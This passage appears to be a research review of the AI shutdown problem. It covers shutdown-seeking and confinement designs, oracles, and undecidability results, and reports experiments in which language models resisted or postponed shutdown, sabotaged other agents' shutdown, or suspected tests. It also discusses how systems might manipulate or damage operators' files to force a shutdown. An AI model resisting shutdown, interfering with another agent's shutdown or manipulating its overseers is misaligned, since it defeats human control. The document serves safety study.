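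The guarantees do not cover an agent that an attacker has modified. Nayebi proves that no general test can tell whether such an agent will ever disobey, because that test could also determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish (the halting problem), which no program can do. It is feasible to check whether the agent disobeys within a limited number of steps.

### Agents whose main goal is to stop

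Designers could also put shutdown at the top of a system's preferences. Conitzer proposes giving a system the main goal of shutting down and, if it fails at that, the secondary goal of being helpful. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson made a closely related proposal in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025).

A system that wants to be shut down would do no work if it could reach its own switch. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 model by Martin and colleagues in which every state gives a negative reward except a permanent "death" state, which gives 0. An agent that knows this goes straight to the death state. Conitzer therefore keeps the switch out of reach of a system with ordinary abilities, so that its best option is to be helpful. People could also promise to shut the system down in exchange for good work.

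In Conitzer's design, the system runs inside a deliberately weak inner sandbox. A fast, simple shutdown button is outside that sandbox but inside a much stronger outer one. Designers try to ensure that any dangerous ability also gives the system a way to shut down. To guard against unrestricted web access, they can create a web page that shuts the system down as soon as anybody visits it. To guard against manipulation, they can let the system open the inner sandbox by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, and make those puzzles easier than manipulating a real person.

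This arrangement is a kind of tripwire, a device that reacts to signs of danger. With an ordinary tripwire, developers have to know what to look for in a system that may be avoiding detection. Conitzer's system would set off the tripwire willingly. Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers would never create a dangerous system if four assumptions held:

1. Any dangerous set of abilities exceeds some weaker set that is enough to reach the button.
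2. Developers test a system between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
3. That system goes straight to the button.
4. Developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and uses them to show where the design could fail. The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy, because developers who want a working product could strengthen the inner sandbox after every shutdown, until a system became dangerous before it could reach the button.

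A system that wants to stop but cannot reach its button may turn to people. It might threaten its operators or do damage so that they switch it off, as Soares and colleagues feared. Conitzer's general answer to manipulation is that it would show the inner sandbox was too strong, because a system able to manipulate people could presumably stop more easily by getting one of them to visit the web page. Conitzer admits that designers may misjudge this. The answer is also weaker against plain damage, because a system could give its operators a reason to stop it by deleting their files, which takes no insight into people. Promising to shut the system down after good work would help only if it expected people to keep the promise.

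Wanting to shut down also doesn't limit what the system does first. It might create other AI systems to make sure it stayed off, or delay its shutdown while it improved its chances of success. If it had an earlier instruction to complete every objective, it might finish the secondary task before stopping. Conitzer would therefore ask for a quick shutdown with little effect on the world, although such limits are hard to specify. The button must also actually stop the system. Otherwise, the system might gather resources to make sure the button press had counted.

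Even a successful shutdown could do harm if people had come to depend on the system. Conitzer suggests making a late escape from the inner sandbox less likely by using puzzles that a system will solve either immediately or never. A system might also waste time looking for a way out, but Conitzer expects designers could make it rational for the system to give up after a short search.

### The designs against the shutdown problem

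| Design | Shuts down when someone presses the button | Neither prevents nor causes the press | Otherwise competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST | Needs separate training, or a switch that works without the agent's help | Yes, if interfering costs enough | Largely, but ignores the risk of early shutdown |
| Nayebi's ordered objectives | Yes, if training succeeds | Yes, if training succeeds | Asks before every action |
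| Shutdown as the main goal | Yes | No, it tries to stop itself | Only while it cannot reach the button |

POST concerns how an agent treats the chance that the shutdown button will be pressed, and does not by itself make the agent shut down when it is. In the forum discussion, Thornley suggests first training the agent to prefer stopping when it receives the signal. POST still seems the most promising answer to the second requirement, because designers do not have to list the ways of interfering with a button or measure the agent's effect on it. The shutdown-seeking design fails Thornley's version of that requirement but would meet Thorstad's, which does not forbid causing a shutdown.

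The ranking changes if the button is broken. A neutral agent would not spend resources to repair it, because a repair only makes early shutdown more likely. Read literally, Nayebi's formula penalises any change to the button's chance of working, including a repair. Of the three agents, only the one that wants to stop has a clear reason to repair the button. Designers cannot give a POST agent that reason, since an agent whose main goal is shutdown is no longer neutral about how long it runs.

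## Theory: what restricting information can and cannot guarantee

Every design described so far depends on the agent's goals, but an information limit should work regardless of them, as long as the limit holds. Decades before anyone proposed such limits for advanced AI, computer scientists were asking whether they can hold.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Faulty results can show the customer that the program did its job badly, but the customer will probably never find out if it secretly passes the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. A confined program can send information only to the customer who called it. Confinement might stop some programs from working, but it should prevent all of them from leaking data.

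It would be enough to forbid a program to call on any other program and to keep any memory between runs. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because ordinary programs constantly rely on the operating system. The operating system must therefore be trustworthy, which means that its designers have to find every path that could carry information out and block each one. Lampson sorted these paths into three categories:

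- **Storage**, which the confined program can write to and another program can read.
- **Legitimate channels**, which the program needs for its normal business, such as sending a bill.
- **Covert channels**, which nobody intended to carry information at all.

Lampson argued that designers could block all three. The customer would decide everything that went into the legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system would enforce those decisions. Where this would take too many resources, designers could instead limit how much information leaked. For example, a strict format for bills might reduce the leak to ten bits (the answers to ten yes-or-no questions), which can still distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 messages. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system, so designers could not be sure they had blocked them all.

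Lampson's customer can safely read the results because the secret was the customer's own. But an AI system's results may themselves be dangerous, because people act on them. Designers could eliminate this danger only by ensuring that nobody saw or used the output, which would make the system useless. Any useful system therefore has at least one channel to the outside world, through the people who use its output.

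### Systems that only answer questions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied question-answering systems, or oracles, and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. One is that an oracle with a bad goal could choose its answers for their effect on the reader, whether or not they were true, and confining the oracle perfectly would not prevent this.

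Operators can reduce an oracle's influence by allowing it fewer answers, but they then learn less from it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a list of answers that people have judged safe. In the most extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

Suppose operators trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. If they ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest, the two halves together can form any of 1,024 messages, which nobody has judged safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the split only if people could check and reward the first half before asking for the second. They also require that the oracle optimize only the reward for its next answer, because otherwise it might spread a harmful message over many harmless-looking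 replies.

People cannot check the answers to some questions, such as which of several research projects to fund. For that question, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The approach's weak point is the list of allowed answers, because people must judge which answers are safe for the oracle to give, and the oracle may understand their effects better than people do.

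### An answer scored only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the motive for manipulation and leaves the oracle free to give long answers. It works as follows:

1. People ask for a figure that they can check later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle answers, but nobody sees the answer yet.
3. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true figure and scores the oracle on its accuracy.
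4. In all other cases, the oracle gets a score of 0 and is off before anyone reads the answer.

The oracle's reward is *I* × *S*, where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is the score for accuracy. Honest answers must earn the highest score on average, and they do if the score is minus the square of the error. For example, if the profit is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 always loses 25 points, while an answer of 10 loses 50 on average.

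An answer can influence people only if they read it, and in those cases the oracle's score is 0 whatever they do next. Manipulating them therefore cannot raise its score. The oracle scores highest by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

This also prevents self-fulfilling predictions. In an experiment with 26 fictional companies, Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that publishing a prediction would change a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, two possible predictions compare as follows:

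| Prediction | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5 |

An ordinary oracle, scored on what happens after publication, would do best to predict 10.5, because publishing that prediction would make it true. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle. Its error fell to zero when its predictions were erased but not when they were published, because it was trained to predict what the profit would be if no one saw the prediction.

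People who want a warning need the answer to that different question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a good prediction of a danger should prove false, because people read it and prevent the danger. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning.

The original design is slow to train because the oracle learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is erased, 1,000 training examples take about 100,000 questions. The design also works only for questions that a machine can score without human help. For example, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The operators also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could foresee this and predict a world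 in which people had read the second one's answer. The oracle's access must still be limited so that it cannot tamper with the scoring system.

### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent meant for more varied work, such as proposing a research plan. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward for every remaining step is 0.

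The argument for safety has four steps:

1. The agent chooses actions only for the reward they bring in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, it has received all the reward for that episode.
4. Power over the outside world is therefore of no use to it.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and the operator leaves after the sixth. The agent gets no reward for the last four steps, whatever the operator does outside. An agent that tried to gain influence through the operator would lose up to 4 points of reward and gain none.

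The agent still has a reason to stop the operator from leaving early, because an early exit would cost it those same 4 points. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may seek power inside the room. Their design addresses the fear that an agent will try to take over the world, but it does not solve the shutdown problem within an episode. A time limit on each episode does restrict how much the agent can gain by delaying.

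The four steps describe how the room works, but the agent acts on its beliefs about the room, which it has to learn. Cohen and colleagues worry that an agent could come to believe its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. It might then favor outcomes in which someone alters that number after the operator leaves. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief about reward fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one.

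Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it uses and β is a number between 0 and 1. Three extra cells reduce a model's starting weight to an eighth if β is 0.5, and to a thousandth if β is 0.1. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the current reward needs more memory than the true model, because it has to represent the outside world as well as the room. Given this assumption, they prove that a small enough β brings the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models for good as close to 1 as desired.

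Cohen and colleagues' evidence for the assumption comes from ten simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or walking. For each task, they looked at the smallest network among the better-than-average agents. Its widest layer had 8 to 24 units in the three simplest tasks. In the two most complex tasks, which were equally complex by their measure, it had 400 and 1,600. They call this evidence preliminary, and it does little to show whether a very capable agent would need a lot of resources to track the outside world.

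Another serious limit is that the proof guarantees safety only eventually, with no date after which the agent is safe. Cohen and colleagues have only informal reasons to expect good behaviour before then. They think the agent would learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over some of its episodes. But no real computer could run the algorithm, because it has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds. Developers would have to approximate it, and the proof does not cover approximations.

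An agent with a harmless motive can still give harmful answers. It gains by convincing the operator, so it has a reason to give a persuasive answer whether or not the answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues do not regard this as a dangerous failure, because people can discover the mistake and ask better questions next time. That seems right for a flawed mathematical argument, but less reassuring for a flawed drug or piece of software that many people would use before anyone found the fault.

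### Why no procedure can check every program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no check operators make before running a system can be perfect. Checking may therefore not remove the need for such designs. The paper's proof, like Nayebi's about modified agents, relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable.

To see why Turing's result holds, suppose a tester could always tell whether a program would finish. A programmer could then write a program that ran the tester on itself, then ran forever if the tester predicted that it would finish and finished if the tester predicted that it would not. The tester would be wrong either way, so no such tester can exist.

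Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a checker could always say, correctly and in a finite time, whether a program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T*. Write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if *T* finishes, and does no harm if *T* runs forever.
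4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* finishes.
5. No procedure can do that for every *T*, so the checker cannot exist.

They apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program on any input and could take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no procedure can always stop a superintelligent system from acting when it would do harm and always let it act when it would not. Haider takes such results to show that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable. Complete control here means that people can fully predict the system's actions and that it always meets every safety requirement.

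### What the proof leaves open

The proof concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program, so any particular program may still be possible to check. For example, a program that adds two numbers and stops clearly will not run forever. After the paper appeared in a journal in 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a reply. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that the result does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems. Engineers normally reason about particular programs, and they have proved mathematically that an operating system meets its specification.

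A problem that no procedure can solve in general can still be solved in particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the busy beaver problem, which asks for the most symbols a program of a given size can write before it finishes. No procedure can solve this for every size. When they wrote, nobody had been able to show whether about 40 programs with only five internal states would finish. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

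A checker can also be useful without being perfect. Suppose operators have 100 programs, of which 90 are harmless, and a checker that approves only those it can prove harmless. If it approves 60, the operators lose 30 harmless programs but run no harmful ones. Turing's result does not rule this out, because the checker can reject any program it cannot prove harmless.

A containment checker that might never finish can still be useful if operators set a deadline, keep the system switched off while the checker runs, and leave it off if they have no answer by then. Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's co-authors, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the theoretical limits make a containment algorithm unusable in effect, which would be true if operators had to wait for it to finish.

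Operators can sometimes prevent harm without predicting it. In the proof, the harmful action is a single labelled step. A guard that let the program run but blocked that step would contain every program the proof constructs, without determining whether *T* finishes. An access limit works in much the same way when it makes an action unavailable to the system. Real harm is harder to block because it seldom comes as a single labelled step. Sending an email is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous, and the guard has to distinguish between the two cases.

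Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply that designers could build systems that can be checked. They answer that formal verification, proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. A superintelligent system would take in the state of the whole world, and people would want it to work on problems like epidemics and climate change. This argument is stronger than the theorem, but it is a judgement about engineering and usefulness, not a proof. Nobody has a precise definition of harm to put in the specification, which would be an obstacle even if the halting problem were solvable.

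They also cite Rice's theorem, a more general result about what no algorithm can decide for all programs, to argue that people might be unable to tell whether a machine was superintelligent. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes this use, finding that the theorem does not apply in general to traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral. The argument from the halting problem does not rely on Rice's theorem.

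The most practical response is probably to verify the limit rather than the AI system itself. It is much easier to prove that a small program always cuts the power when an authorised person asks than to prove that a large neural network will never do harm. Carey, for example, proposes putting a small, verified piece of code behind the off-switch. Such a proof covers only what the specification includes, so it can't rule out a channel that nobody thought of, which was Lampson's worry in 1973.

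### Keeping a system ignorant of its off-switch

Information limits and off-switches can interfere with each other. MuZero cannot plan to avoid being shut down because it has no information about its off-switch. For the same reason, it could never report that the switch was broken. A robot that had no information about where its switch was might also block it by accident.

Most of the designs in the previous sections need an agent that knows about its switch. In the off-switch game, the machine will give something up to repair its switch only because it can foresee how a person would use the switch. Nayebi's agent has to estimate how its actions affect the switch, and Conitzer's has to recognise the button as a way to stop. Keeping an agent ignorant of its switch suits systems that people can stop without the agent's cooperation, but only until the agent learns about the switch.

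A capable system may not stay ignorant of its off-switch. Cohen and colleagues remark that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists without ever observing it, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on BoMAI, repeats the point. Such an agent could presumably also infer that somebody is able to turn it off. A language model can reach that conclusion more easily, since its training text often mentions machines with off-switches. Filtering could remove some of that text, but a model that had never read about switching things off would know very little about machines. BoMAI's safety argument avoids this problem because it is meant to hold even if the agent knows everything.

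Operators may do better to let a system know that it has an off-switch but withhold the details. The system can know that an authorised person may stop it, and how to report a fault, without knowing when the next shutdown is due or having access to the switch. Claude 4 relied on such details in the test by Lynch and colleagues. Operators would still have to test this arrangement, because Garber and colleagues proved that withholding information from a machine can make it defer less.

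People can also make up for a system's lack of information about the switch by inspecting it themselves. If they test the switch every 30 days, a fault that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for 15 days on average. Daily tests would reduce the average to half a day. A system that had information about the switch could report the fault at once, but only if its goals favored keeping the switch working.

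## Experiments: do current models stop when told to?

Researchers test whether a language model stops on request by giving it a task, telling it to stop partway through, and recording what it does next. Recent models usually stop when the instruction is clear, but how often they stop varies widely with the model, the task and the wording of the request.

### The maths-problem test

Thorstad describes the best-known test, from 2025, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and to run a command after each one to get the next. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

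OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the test, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when it was also told to stop even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

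Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with Grok 4 and that the results for the other twelve models might even be evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. That is a fair reading of the runs that included an instruction about shutdown. In the runs without one, o3 and GPT-5 did about as badly as Grok 4, and operators may not always remember to include the instruction.

BlueDot's small replication, *Shutdown resistance revisited*, found that OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 per cent of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow it, compared with 23.4 per cent in the original study. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 8 and 22 per cent, so the two results are compatible.

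### Why clearer instructions worked

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* looked for the cause by running its own version of the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times with each set of instructions. It used a stricter measure, which counted the model as compliant only if its next action was to ask for another problem, triggering the shutdown.

| What the instructions said about shutdown | Complied at once |
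|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

In the other 93 per cent of runs, the model often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, which the original measure would not have counted as resistance. Sometimes it issued no command because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown. The researchers therefore also told it to keep asking for problems, so the last two rows reflect both a clearer priority and a clearer explanation of how to comply.

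The same instructions worked for o3 and o4-mini, which never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. But a model that never fails in 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. Google DeepMind does not claim that its wording would work everywhere. Schlatter and colleagues' clarified instructions were less effective, including when Google DeepMind tried them in its version of the test.

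Google DeepMind's explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous. The user had asked the model to answer the maths problems and also to comply with a shutdown that would prevent it from submitting the answers. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or keep its progress. All three models complied every time when the shutdown message came only after they had submitted their answers. The researchers saw no strong evidence that the models valued survival for its own sake, but did not rule it out.

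A commenter on the post replied that putting the task first is what instrumental convergence predicts. In the commenter's view, the model reasons that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, but for now an explicit instruction outweighs that reasoning. The commenter expected the reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the investigators answered that the results show at most a narrow effect, in which a model avoids a particular shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task. The investigator did not see them as evidence that training had given models a general tendency to preserve themselves. The commenter thought no separate tendency was needed, because a model that thought harder would apply the same reasoning to more situations.

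The experiment cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the same results. Russell's coffee-fetching robot would also let people switch it off once it had delivered the coffee. Google DeepMind's evidence counts against an innate survival drive, but the theory does not require one. Encouragingly for operators, a sentence or two of instruction fixed the problem, but they have to foresee the conflict to write those sentences. Google DeepMind itself regards harm from unclear instructions as a legitimate concern.

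*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to separate self-interest from concern for results. A model is given performance figures for a system in use and for a better replacement, and makes the same decision twice, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. Since the figures do not change, a different answer must come from the role or from chance. This would be more informative about motive than the maths test, although a model may treat a role in a prompt differently from a real threat to replace it.

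### Interrupting recorded work

The maths test used one artificial task. ShutdownMod, the method that Biyani and colleagues published in October 2026, can turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test:

1. Take a record of an agent at work, including its instructions, its messages and the results of its commands.
2. Cut the record off at some point.
3. Add a shutdown request and give the result to the model under test, as if it had been doing the work itself.
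4. Record whether the model stops, postpones, refuses or carries on.

Biyani and colleagues took 50 records from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (bugs to fix in public software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). They tested seven models with six requests at ten points in each record, for a total of 7 × 150 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 tests.

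Each request carried a digital signature. An operator signs a message with a secret key, and others can use the matching public key to check whether the message came from that operator. The model's instructions identified the operator's key, and the model could ask the test software to check the signature before deciding whether to stop. Stopping without checking also counted as compliance.

The overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

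| Non-compliance (%) | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |

No model complied in every test. (GPT-5.6-Sol's non-compliance rate on SWE-bench was 0.03 per cent before rounding.) These rates leave out replies in which the model neither stopped nor did any work, such as blank or garbled ones. On Terminal-Bench, the models registered a stop in only 90.3 per cent of tests, so they failed to stop in 9.7 per cent, almost three times the 3.6 per cent reported. A garbled reply is not a sign of resistance, but it leaves the agent running if the operator relies on the agent to stop itself.

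The reason given for the shutdown also mattered:

| Non-compliance by request (%) | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order to stop | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Emergency halt from a human overseer | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Outage elsewhere needs the resources | 0.7 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Scheduled shutdown | 1.0 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Task cancelled | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Budget for text processing 95% used | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

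In all three settings, models failed to comply least often when the task was cancelled. This fits the idea that models carry on in order to finish the task, since nobody wants the result of a cancelled task, but the requests also differ in other ways. Some individual rates were much higher than the averages. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5 per cent of the outage messages, and Kimi with 11.3 per cent of the scheduled shutdowns.

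Compliance showed no steady trend as the work progressed. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of the record to 1.2 per cent in the last, partly because more models replied that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, mainly because it dismissed fewer requests as suspicious.

### Checking who sent the request

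Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks with unsigned requests and no means of checking them. They report much more non-compliance in these runs, including the 47.5 per cent for Qwen on Terminal-Bench. But they scored the two sets of runs differently, because blank and garbled replies counted as non-compliance only in the runs without the check. A fairer comparison uses the share of tests in which a model did not register a stop. For Terminal-Bench, their figures give:

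| | No stop, without the check (%) | No stop, with the check (%) | Stops for planted requests (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 1.2 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7 | 28.5 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3 | 0.6 | 15 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0 | 6.1 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1 | 5.9 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5 | 26.1 | 0 |

Six of the seven models stopped more often when they could check the signature. The seventh, DeepSeek, stopped much less often, mostly because it neither stopped nor continued the task in a fifth of its replies. The more complicated reply format may have caused this. On SWE-bench, every model stopped more often with the check except Grok, which stopped every time with or without it.

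The last column covers stop requests that the researchers planted in files and data, which the models should have ignored. The four models that stopped most reliably for genuine requests without the check also stopped for 58 of their 128 planted requests (45 per cent). The other three stopped for only 6 of 96.

But a model can make fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other. All the planted requests used the wording of the overseer's emergency halt, while the rates for genuine requests are averages over six wordings. When genuine requests used the emergency wording, Kimi and DeepSeek stopped every time and Fable 5 failed to stop in 4 per cent of cases. These three models told genuine requests from planted ones fairly well without any signature, presumably by noticing where the text appeared.

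A signature check helps against impostors only if the model uses it. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in 99.7 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tests with the check available, but verified the signature in only 6.9 per cent of them, so it would probably also stop for many unsigned requests. The main runs contained only genuine requests, so they do not show how models respond when a signature fails the check. Operators could avoid depending on the model by having ordinary software verify each request and stop the agent from outside.

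### The reasons models gave

Biyani and colleagues used a separate model to label the reason in each non-compliant reply:

| Stated reason (% of labelled non-compliant replies) | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop but chooses to postpone | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
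| No reason | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

(Less common reasons make up the rest.)

Most of the suspicious replies on Terminal-Bench came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in those cases. Better ways to verify who sent a request might prevent much non-compliance, but they would not help when a model puts its task first. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant replies came after the software had confirmed the signature. Kimi sometimes treated the budget warning as a deadline, writing in one reply, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

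Some of the measured non-compliance is probably due to misunderstanding. In nearly a fifth of the SWE-chat cases, the model agreed to stop, asked for no extra time and mentioned no unfinished work, but chose the command for postponing instead of the one for stopping. The mistake matters in practice because an automatic system would treat it as a refusal, but it is weak evidence about the model's willingness to stop.

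In most non-compliant replies on the two benchmarks, the model issued another command for the task. Operators who watched only for explicit refusals and postponements would have missed 83 per cent of non-compliant replies on SWE-bench and 71 per cent on Terminal-Bench.

A model can give a plausible reason for its behaviour that played no part in its choice. On SWE-bench, more than half of the non-compliant replies gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues therefore treat the labels as descriptions of what the models wrote, and do not claim to have found why the models did not comply.

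### Interfering with another agent's shutdown

When several AI agents work together, one may be able to affect whether another shuts down. Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller and colleagues tested 17 models for this in *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, published in September 2026. According to Financial Express, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents, against 8.4 per cent of control runs. Interference was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part. Explicitly telling agents not to interfere reduced interference but did not eliminate it.

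A conflict between a task and a stop order cannot explain this result. *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (etailment, 2026) reports that the researchers deliberately gave the agents nothing to finish and asked them only to explore their surroundings. Interference almost disappeared when the agents had an unrelated task, but it rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown. Agents also interfered less when the shutdown looked routine or when the other agent was unfamiliar.

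Agents in real use normally have work to do, so the 38.3 per cent probably overstates how often they would interfere. The rise when the task itself triggered a shutdown is more worrying, because some agents supervise others. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes companies that are starting to use agents to supervise other agents. An operator who leaves the off-switch to a supervising agent relies on that agent to use it.

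*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a similar result from an earlier study. Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown, and all seven acted to protect the other model. The researchers suggest that models may copy how humans protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either cause would differ from the one in Russell's argument.

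### Whether models recognise a test

Google DeepMind found signs in Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning that the model sometimes suspected a test. The model considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs with no instruction about shutdown, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number of non-compliant runs with an advance warning. This suspicion may have made the results look worse, because the model may have thought that it was supposed to find a way round the shutdown. People usually have the opposite worry, that models will behave better when they suspect a test. The figures cover only non-compliant runs, so they don't show whether suspicion was rarer in compliant ones.

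Biyani and colleagues asked two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to judge how likely each conversation was to come from a test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were:

| | Before the shutdown request | With the request and reply |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| SWE-chat | 0.43 | 0.79 |

The request itself makes a real developer's session look much more like a test. But the judges readily suspected tests in general, and gave an average score of 0.81 even to a separate collection of conversations from actual use. The interrupted SWE-chat sessions looked about as realistic as those conversations.

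In SWE-chat, the judges gave lower scores to sessions with later interruptions (0.74 near the end, against 0.85 near the start). Non-compliance stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent wherever the interruption came. If models complied mainly because they recognised the test, one might expect more non-compliance where the test was harder to recognise. The result is only weak evidence against this explanation, because neither judge was among the models under test and the judges' scores do not measure what the tested models recognised.

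### Stronger models and other goals

These results show no clear trend to project onto future models. In the maths test, the most capable models resisted most when they had no instruction about shutdown. In a side test, Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models a plain, unsigned order to stop on 50 SWE-bench tasks each. The small Qwen 3.5 9B failed to stop in 78 per cent of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 44 per cent, while Anthropic's Opus 5 and six other models stopped every time. (A model that stops 50 times out of 50 could still have a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent.) Grok 4 did worst in the maths test and Grok 4.6 was among the best in ShutdownMod, but the tests are too different to show how much of that change is improvement.

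A stronger model might also avoid shutdown in ways these measurements miss. ShutdownMod blocks the model's task commands and records only its immediate response to a request that has already arrived. A model that persuaded its operators never to send a request would score as fully compliant, even though it would violate the second condition in Thornley's shutdown problem. Biyani and colleagues suggest testing for this by letting agents influence whether and when a request arrives.

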